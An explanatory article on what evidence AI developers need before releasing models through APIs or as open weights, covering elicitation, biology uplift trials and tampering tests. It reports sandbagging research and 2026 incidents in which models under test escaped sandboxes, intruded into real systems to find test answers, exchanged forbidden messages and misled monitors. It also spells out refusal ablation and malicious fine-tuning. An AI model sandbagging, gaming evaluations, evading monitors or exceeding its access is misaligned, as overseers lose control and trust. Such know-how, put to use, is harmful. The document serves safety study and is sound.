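# What AI developers must show before releasing a model through an API or as open weights

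## What does it mean to release a model, and what has to be shown first?

A developer releases an AI model when it gives people outside the company a way to use it. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and answer requests over the internet. Others publish the model itself as a file, which anyone can then run, study and change. This choice determines how much the developer can still do if the model turns out to be dangerous. It also determines what evidence of safety the developer needs before release, and publishing the file can require much stronger evidence than answering requests over the internet.

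### Weights, APIs and fine-tuning

The file holds the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. Nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them and a modest amount of code to run them has the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they fill at least 405 gigabytes of memory, even in a compressed format.

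An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send a request to the provider's computers and get the model's answer back. Apps such as ChatGPT do the same for a person at a keyboard. A model offered in either way is called a served model, and its weights stay with the provider. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

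Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A company might use it to adapt a model to legal drafting, or to a language that the original training covered poorly. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can also change behaviour the developer deliberately trained, such as refusing dangerous requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users unknowingly weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage.

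### Four release methods and the controls they leave

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, and so did Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, though the two lists divide the range differently. For questions of safety evidence, four release methods are enough:

- **Limited access:** the developer serves the model to people it has chosen. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in this way because of cybersecurity concerns.
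- **Public API:** anyone who opens an account can send requests.
- **Fine-tuning API:** customers can also upload training examples and get their own version of the model, which still runs on the provider's computers.
- **Downloadable weights:** anyone can take a copy.

| Release method | Filter inputs and outputs | Check who the users are | Watch use | Patch | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
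| Limited access | Yes | Yes, before access begins | Yes, across few accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Public API | Yes | Yes, if the provider asks for identification | Yes, mostly by automated means | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning API | Yes, but customers can train refusals away | Yes, as with a public API | Yes, including the training examples, which customers can disguise | Yes | Yes, customers' versions included |
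| Downloadable weights | No; users can switch off any filter that comes with the model | No | No | Only by publishing a new version, which nobody has to adopt | No; websites can delist the model, but copies remain |

The largest change in the table comes in the last row, where the weights become public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the "critical boundary" at the same point. A fine-tuning API is harder to classify because it gives customers some of a downloader's ability to change the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used a closed model's fine-tuning API to remove its trained protections. A provider can inspect the examples a customer uploads, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*,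 list detecting disguised harmful examples as an unsolved problem. The provider can still close the account and delete the altered model.

Limited access belongs in the top row only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case and gave the weights to those it approved. Brammer recounts that the weights were circulating online one week after Meta began taking requests. Theft of the weights would have the same effect on a served model, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

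The entries for downloadable weights also need qualification. A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged military use of Meta's models in China, which Meta's licence prohibited. Hardware requirements limit use more effectively. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end graphics processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. But users can rent the hardware, and some smaller models run on a personal computer. The developer also doesn't control access to hardware, so it can't tighten that limit when something goes wrong.

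This loss of control is also why many users value open weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to another company, and no provider can take the model away from a researcher halfway through a study. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from China, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best then available.

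### Capability, tendency and safeguard

Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a nerve agent and gets a polite refusal. The model may not know the chemistry, it may know it and decline to answer, or it may have begun a useful answer that a separate program caught and replaced. These cases look much the same to the tester, but they have very different consequences for release.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a model's capability, roughly, as what the model would usually succeed at if it tried. Tendency, which researchers also call propensity, is how the model usually behaves. A model may be able to guide someone towards a bioweapon and still refrain. A safeguard is any measure that stops a harmful capability from being used. Filters, account checks and monitoring are safeguards outside the model. Trained refusal is both a safeguard inside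 the model and a tendency.

Refusal is a weak safeguard once other people control the model. The method in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) depends on being able to shift a model's tendencies. Testers use system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3 for a given trait. Trained refusal is presumably harder to shift than most traits by instructions alone, but fine-tuning can shift it. By contrast, an attacker has to supply any capability that the model never had.

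A model's capability matters for misuse to the extent that it provides uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means available. In a hypothetical trial, 10 out of 100 novices complete a hazardous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 16 out of a similar 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is six percentage points. If the comparison group also had last year's best open-weight model, the uplift might shrink to almost nothing, even though the new model would be exactly as capable as before. How informative an uplift figure is therefore depends on its comparison group.

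Developers turn such measurements into decisions using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Zhang describes the companies' published policies as sets of if-then commitments, under which a model that crosses a threshold in some domain must have certain protections. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out a threshold named "High" for biological and chemical capability, another for cyber capability and a third for AI self-improvement. These rules are mostly the companies' own, and Zhang doubts that anyone yet knows whether they would hold under pressure.

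### Safe operating parameters

A judgement that a model is safe always assumes some conditions of use, even if nobody writes them down. The conditions (users, tools, volume, safeguards) for which a developer has evidence that a model is acceptably safe can be called its "safe operating parameters", though this is not a standard term in the field. The judgement does not cover use outside those conditions, just as certifying a lift for eight people does not cover twenty.

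Suppose a developer has a model so good at chemistry that it crosses the company's own threshold because, when it doesn't refuse, it gives a chemistry graduate real help towards making a toxic agent. The developer offers the model to 300 university and pharmaceutical laboratories after checking who they are. They use it through an API, with no web search or connection to laboratory equipment, and each can send up to 200 requests a day. A filter screens every question and answer for dangerous compounds, and staff read the conversations it flags. Outside testers spend six weeks trying to get past these safeguards, but staff notice them before they obtain anything useful. The developer concludes that the model is acceptably safe for these users under these conditions, which seems reasonable.

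Then the developer publishes the weights, and access expands from the 300 laboratories to anyone with the hardware. A downloader can connect the model to the web or to a laboratory robot, and can ask it as many questions as their hardware can handle. The filter is either absent or optional, and the developer's staff have no conversations to read. The model still refuses dangerous requests when first downloaded, which will deter careless users and those without the skill to alter it, but will not stop someone who fine-tunes the refusals away.

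Only the capability measurement from the original judgement still applies, and it is a lower bound. A downloader with better tools or more training examples may get more out of the model than the testers did. In this case the measurement also counts against publication, because the model was over the threshold and was judged safe only because of its safeguards. If the testers had found it far below the threshold, even after fine-tuning it to bring out the capability, that finding would still mostly hold, because it never depended on a filter.

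The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a provider gives a served model a new tool or opens it to a new group of users. The earlier evidence may not cover the new conditions, but in this case the provider can undo the change.

### A rollback and a release beyond recall

OpenAI reversed a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The fault was clear by Sunday. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

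The tests before launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, so they had little chance of catching a fault in the model's own tendencies. OpenAI was able to withdraw the update, which limited the harm and kept the episode to less than a week. The same control later let OpenAI remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, bring it back when users complained, and then set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

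In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could revert GPT-4o but had no means of reverting gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. On the day of release, OpenAI wrote that attackers might fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access. If someone found a fault in gpt-oss-120b comparable to GPT-4o's, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask websites to take the old one down, a step that Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but copies already downloaded would keep working as before.

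### Two burdens of proof

Before release, a developer must show that it has explored the model's capabilities and that the safeguards hold. Exploring capabilities means deliberately searching for the most the model can do in dangerous domains, rather than only recording how it responds to ordinary requests. The safeguards must hold against people trying to get past them and under the conditions in which the model will actually be used.

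Neither is mathematical proof. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence the more effort went into it, so the developer has to report how it searched, with what tools and for how long, along with the result.

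When a model is released through an API, strong safeguards can make up for worrying capabilities, and the provider can revise its judgement as it watches people use the model. With downloadable weights, the developer can count only on safeguards built into the weights, and only to the extent that they survive tampering. The case for release therefore depends almost entirely on the model's capabilities, including those it could gain after release. Before publishing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might.

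People disagree about whether developers should have to carry these burdens at all. Özcan and colleagues want models opened only when there is credible evidence that their risks can be managed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later. When the evidence is thin, the first position would keep the weights private, while the NTIA's would allow their release. The fact that release is irreversible, while withheld weights can still be published later, favours caution. But delay also has drawbacks, mostly for researchers and small companies that cannot train such models themselves, and if a model is too weak to do serious harm, the stricter rule would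 add very little safety in return.

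## How can a developer find out what harm a model could do?

In capability exploration, which research papers usually call elicitation, the developer chooses a kind of harm, sets tasks that stand in for it, removes whatever would hold the model back, and keeps trying until more effort no longer improves the results. The hard part is interpreting failure, because a model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

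### From a threat to a test

A developer starts with a threat scenario, which describes who would do the harm, what they already have and where a model might help them. "Could this model help with bioweapons?" is too vague to test, but a developer can design an experiment to find out whether the model could help someone with no laboratory training produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. A trained virologist stuck on one step is a different scenario and would need a different experiment.

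Testers can't have a model do real harm, so they choose harmless proxy tasks that need similar skills. For virus production, they can use a virus that doesn't cause disease. In cybersecurity, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

At this stage, testers need a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests. The version that the public will use refuses dangerous requests, and testers could mistake a refusal for an inability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a helpful-only version may not exist, since companies may train refusal and other skills together. The developer then has to make one. The paper also found that Meta had described some cybersecurity tests as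 "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests.

Filters around the model cause the same confusion. When outside testers ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed some questions to an older model or returned no answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A tester who counted the missing answers as failures was partly measuring the safeguards. The developer can avoid this by switching off the filters during testing, which is called guardrail-free testing.

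The model also needs the tools an attacker would have, such as web access and a place to run code, and enough computing time to use them. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers also have to fine-tune the model as an attacker might.

The developer then needs something to compare the score with. If a model answers 40% of a set of virology questions correctly, that is alarming if specialists answer 30% correctly and much less so if they answer 90%. But beating specialists on written questions doesn't guarantee that a model is useful to a beginner in a laboratory, who may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. To find out whether it is, the developer needs a trial in which people attempt the task with and without the model. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from tests of the model alone.

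### Low scores and weak tests

Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on one task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when testers raise that cap. They all work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The team let each model summarise its earlier work so it could continue for longer, and let it submit answers repeatedly.

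Raising the token cap from 64,000 to 5 million added an average of about 12 percentage points to scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about as much on the mathematics test FrontierMath, though that figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. The extra tokens made almost no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that people already run with a large token budget, or on the medical test HealthBench.

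In McFadyen and colleagues' results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag cybersecurity tasks, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens, so the scores are a lower bound on what the models can do. Newer models also tended to score higher when they had large token budgets. A developer that tests every new model with the same small budget could therefore see little change between generations, even as the models quickly became more useful to an attacker willing to run them for longer.

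The models also gained more on Humanity's Last Exam when they were told whether each answer was right, an average of 15.5 points compared with 8.3 without that feedback. Someone attacking a computer system often learns immediately whether the attack worked, while someone following faulty laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks. Testers should give the model roughly the feedback that a person in the threat scenario would get.

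### Capabilities hidden on purpose

A model can also do badly on a test it could pass, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so strategically, or because a dishonest developer trained it to. A clumsy attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might also only hide it. Testers can't easily tell whether their methods would uncover a hidden ability in a real model, because they don't know what abilities it has. Researchers have therefore tested such methods by deliberately hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

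Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They found that fine-tuning worked well for restoring the lost performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while a multiple-choice test needed a few hundred. Training on one set of problems also restored performance on others, even some locked behind a different password. Incorrect examples recovered less, however many the researchers used. When they had only weak examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, still recovered most of the performance in many cases. Fine-tuning is least reliable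 for finding abilities that exceed the testers' own, because the testers can't supply good examples.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned the experiment into a contest. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify those two. In the first phase, the searchers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. The first team had given the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the searchers classified two of the five correctly.

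Training did recover the hidden abilities. A single correct answer to a question from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. A developer can still base a release decision on the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now. A more serious limitation is that it only worked with examples from the same test, so testers need a person or another model that can already do the dangerous task. The team also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that came to underperform by itself.

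A newer method changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) identified a signal that differed between honest and underperforming answers, then set it to its value in honest answers at a few points inside the model. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance across eleven password-locked models. A signal found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, which would help testers who have no dangerous examples to train on. However, the signal differed depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so testers who don't know the cause may not know what to look for.

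Much less is known about underperformance in models that companies release. Anthropic wrote in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's testing, that its monitoring had found no sandbagging. That is somewhat reassuring, though Taylor and colleagues' searchers had also looked hard and missed a case.

Models seem to recognise tests more often than they used to. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 put such recognition into words significantly more than earlier models had. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had recognised a test and that this had affected something it did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation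 awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no indication of how far, or in which direction, the recognition changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because without the size of the effect an outsider can't tell how much to discount the results. The audits were about tendencies, so the 43% figure is not evidence that the model concealed an ability.

### A trial with 153 beginners

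*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI models help beginners in a biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

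All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. After that they worked alone. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The five tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing all of the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

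None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either. The closest was growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. The models were weakest at DNA assembly, where they often supplied wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

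The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, which the team devised after seeing how few people finished, the AI group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was probably modest.

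The trial is limited evidence about a model released today. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving only in August, and all of these are now several generations old. Since then, specialised biology tools have improved and people have had another year to get used to AI. The participants were beginners, so the trial didn't measure how much a trained biologist would gain. They also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Developers could still repeat the design with current models, more participants and tasks that more people can finish.

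### What a run of failures can prove

The same caution applies when a model fails every time. Suppose it makes 60 independent attempts at a dangerous task without a single success. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the test can't rule out a success rate of just under 5% per attempt. Dividing three by the number of failures approximates this limit, here 3/60, or 5%.

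Even at a success rate of 5%, an attacker can keep trying. The chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a person with 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The 5% is the upper bound from the test, and the true rate may well be zero. But to limit the chance of any success in 100 attempts to 1%, a developer would have to show a rate of about one in 10,000 per attempt, which would take roughly 30,000 attempts without a success. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times per model in each test condition. That is a sensible number for comparing models, but five failures on one task leave an upper bound of 45% on the success rate.

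The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker uses the same methods as the testers. Sixty runs with the same instructions and tools may all fail for the same reason, and someone who changes the tools may have a quite different chance of success. But repetition helps an attacker less when each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory, or when they can't tell which of 100 answers is right. A provider that serves a model can also include a limit on attempts in its safe operating parameters, which a developer can't do once the weights are public.

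### How much exploration is enough

No agreed standard exists for how thoroughly a developer should search for the harm a model could do. Hong and colleagues note that researchers haven't even settled how much a model would have to help a beginner for the help to count as meaningful. A developer can still look for signs that its search has gone far enough.

Test results are better evidence of a model's full ability if extra effort has stopped raising its scores. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to report scores over a range of computing budgets, so that readers can see whether performance has levelled off. If scores are still rising at the largest budget the developer can afford, the developer should treat the result as a lower bound and require it to fall well below its capability threshold. Levelling off isn't conclusive, because poor tools or a limit on the number of steps can also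 stop a model from improving.

A developer could also adapt Greenblatt and colleagues' method to check its own testers. It would lock an ability behind a password in a copy of the model and see whether the testers can recover it. If they can't recover an ability known to be there, their failure to find others is weak evidence that the model lacks them. This check would cost less than a trial on people, and it would test the testers' skill as well as their tools.

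Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that plans to publish them needs to search more thoroughly for possible harms than one that will only offer the model through an API. It also needs to allow for well-funded users who can spend far more on computing than the testers did.

### Results before and after safeguards

Once a developer has tested the helpful-only model, it can run the same tests on the version it plans to release, with safeguards in place. Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both sets of results, because either can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very dangerous to anyone who gets past the refusals or steals the weights. And if the only published result is that the helpful-only model is dangerous, nobody outside the company can judge whether it is safe to offer through an API. They distinguish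 four cases:

| Dangerous capability without safeguards | Refusal with safeguards | Bowen and colleagues' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe to serve or to publish |
| None found | Weak | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Found | Strong | May be safe to serve with restrictions; keep the weights private |
| Found | Weak | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

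A review of company reports in early 2025 found that few included test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only results with safeguards, while Anthropic focused on results without them. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included no safety tests.

The main argument against publishing everything is that detailed results could show attackers where a model is most useful. Bowen and colleagues accept that some details should stay private, and suggest that companies at least publish whether a model crossed a given threshold and give the methods and full results to government bodies. That seems a reasonable compromise, although the public would have to rely on those bodies to notice weak testing. Their third case is also stricter than it looks, because it rules out publishing weights whenever testers find a dangerous capability,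 even if equally capable weights are already public and the marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds, is small.

### When the tests reached real systems

Capability exploration involves removing a model's safeguards, giving it tools and setting it difficult goals. In 2026, models in these conditions broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most extensive case. In July, models in an internal evaluation got around the controls that kept them off the internet and entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, looking for answers to test tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in messages they weren't supposed to be exchanging. OpenAI had software for monitoring models'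 written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. One of its teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how much those signs mattered.

Anthropic's four incidents began when a misconfiguration left an outside partner's test environments, which were supposed to be sealed, connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it had no access. In one case the model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Its tests before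 release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them, and they missed the worst of the incidents.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July, for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty task description made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits.

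The three organisations have since changed how they test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of outside partners that run cybersecurity tests with its safeguards reduced:

- The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. Testers check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Before testing starts, the model itself tries to find a way out of the sandbox, under close human supervision.
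- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The prompt states which systems and actions are off limits, as instructions. Telling a model "you should not access the internet" still works if someone has configured the network wrongly, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stops it if the model goes out of bounds.

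AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring. Its security team caught the July activity through general network checks, but only after it had gone on for days. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said detection after the fact would not be enough. At OpenAI, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. OpenAI also plans to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

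Containment can make a model's capability score too low, because a model in a sealed sandbox lacks the internet access an attacker would have. Testers can copy useful websites and software into the sandbox, or allow a few closely monitored connections, but some difference from real conditions will remain. A developer should report these restrictions with the score and allow for them when judging how far the model is below a capability threshold.

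## How is a model tested when anyone will be able to change it?

A developer that offers a model through an API can test the same system its customers will use. Once the weights are public, other people can run the model without the developer's filters, train away its refusals, and build it into systems the developer can't predict. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore has to alter the model as an attacker would and measure what the altered versions can do.

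The developer can change the model as others might and test the changed version, which can score very differently from the one it plans to release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and other OpenAI researchers describe how the company tested gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. The version prepared for release scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score measured only how reliably it refused. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

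### Taking the refusals out

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) presents software that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and tests the model before and after. One of its two removal methods is to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies. One person could write that many examples by hand.

The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. As a language model reads text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. An attacker runs some harmful prompts and some harmless ones through the model, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Doing this at every layer gives a set of candidates for the "refusal direction", the direction in which activations shift when the model is about to refuse. The attacker keeps the candidate r whose removal reduces refusals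 most while leaving the answers to harmless prompts alone, and then removes it from each weight matrix W that adds to the activations:

W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

Multiplying both sides by rᵀ shows why this works. Because rᵀr equals ‖r‖², the two terms on the right cancel, leaving rᵀW′ = 0. Whatever the input, the altered matrix contributes nothing in the direction of r, so the signal that used to precede a refusal doesn't form.

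The method used to modify a model affects its measured capability. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama 3 family, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Refusal ablation barely changed answer quality. A developer that tried only a crude form of fine-tuning could damage the model and then mistake the damage for a lack of capability.

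Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves, because others publish altered copies. Enthusiasts call models that have been through refusal ablation "abliterated". *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that such copies have almost no guardrails. A developer therefore can't rely on the average user's lack of skill, since one skilled person can upload an altered copy for everyone else.

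### A gap that grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimated these capabilities by multiplying two measurements. The first was accuracy on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The second was the share of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons with which the model complied. They would have preferred to use realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such set, and publishing one would itself be risky.

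In the Llama 3 family, accuracy rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly affected accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically less than 5% to up to 95%.

Rounded versions of these figures show how the gap grows. Suppose a small model has 55% accuracy, a large one has 85%, and stripping the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both. The small model's score rises from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the large model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The gap is 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one, even though the attack worked equally well on both. A developer that tested only the original versions would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

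The researchers found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Two families are a small sample, but the pattern probably extends to others trained in the same way because the explanation is simple. Larger models know more, and their refusals are still easy to remove. The exact scores are less reliable. Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still score 0.25. Multiplying the two measurements also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger.

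Altering a model can also be informative when the developer doesn't intend to publish its weights. Any set of test prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst a model will do, because somebody may later find a prompt that draws out worse behavior. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven attacks on models whose makers had tried to remove harmful knowledge. Five attacks changed only the input, and six changed the weights or activations. The success of the tampering attacks predicted how well other input attacks would do, and the estimates tended to be cautious. Fine-tuning could undo even the best removal methods within 16 training steps. Testers with access to the weights, or at least to a fine-tuning API, can therefore fine-tune a model to learn something about the likely effect of prompts they haven't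 thought of.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues went further than removing refusals. They used malicious fine-tuning, their name for adversarial fine-tuning, to imitate an attacker with technical expertise, good systems for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of seven figures in US dollars. Such an attacker can't afford to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can give an existing one a lot of extra training. The team trained a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

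The team fine-tuned the model in two ways. In anti-refusal training, it rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. The model's refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and with a little adjustment it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In domain-specific training, the team tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. The team left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because it judged that the model was far from the threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

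For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included public and internal sets of biology questions, as well as the anti-refusal data. In early experiments, the model had trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, so the team had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

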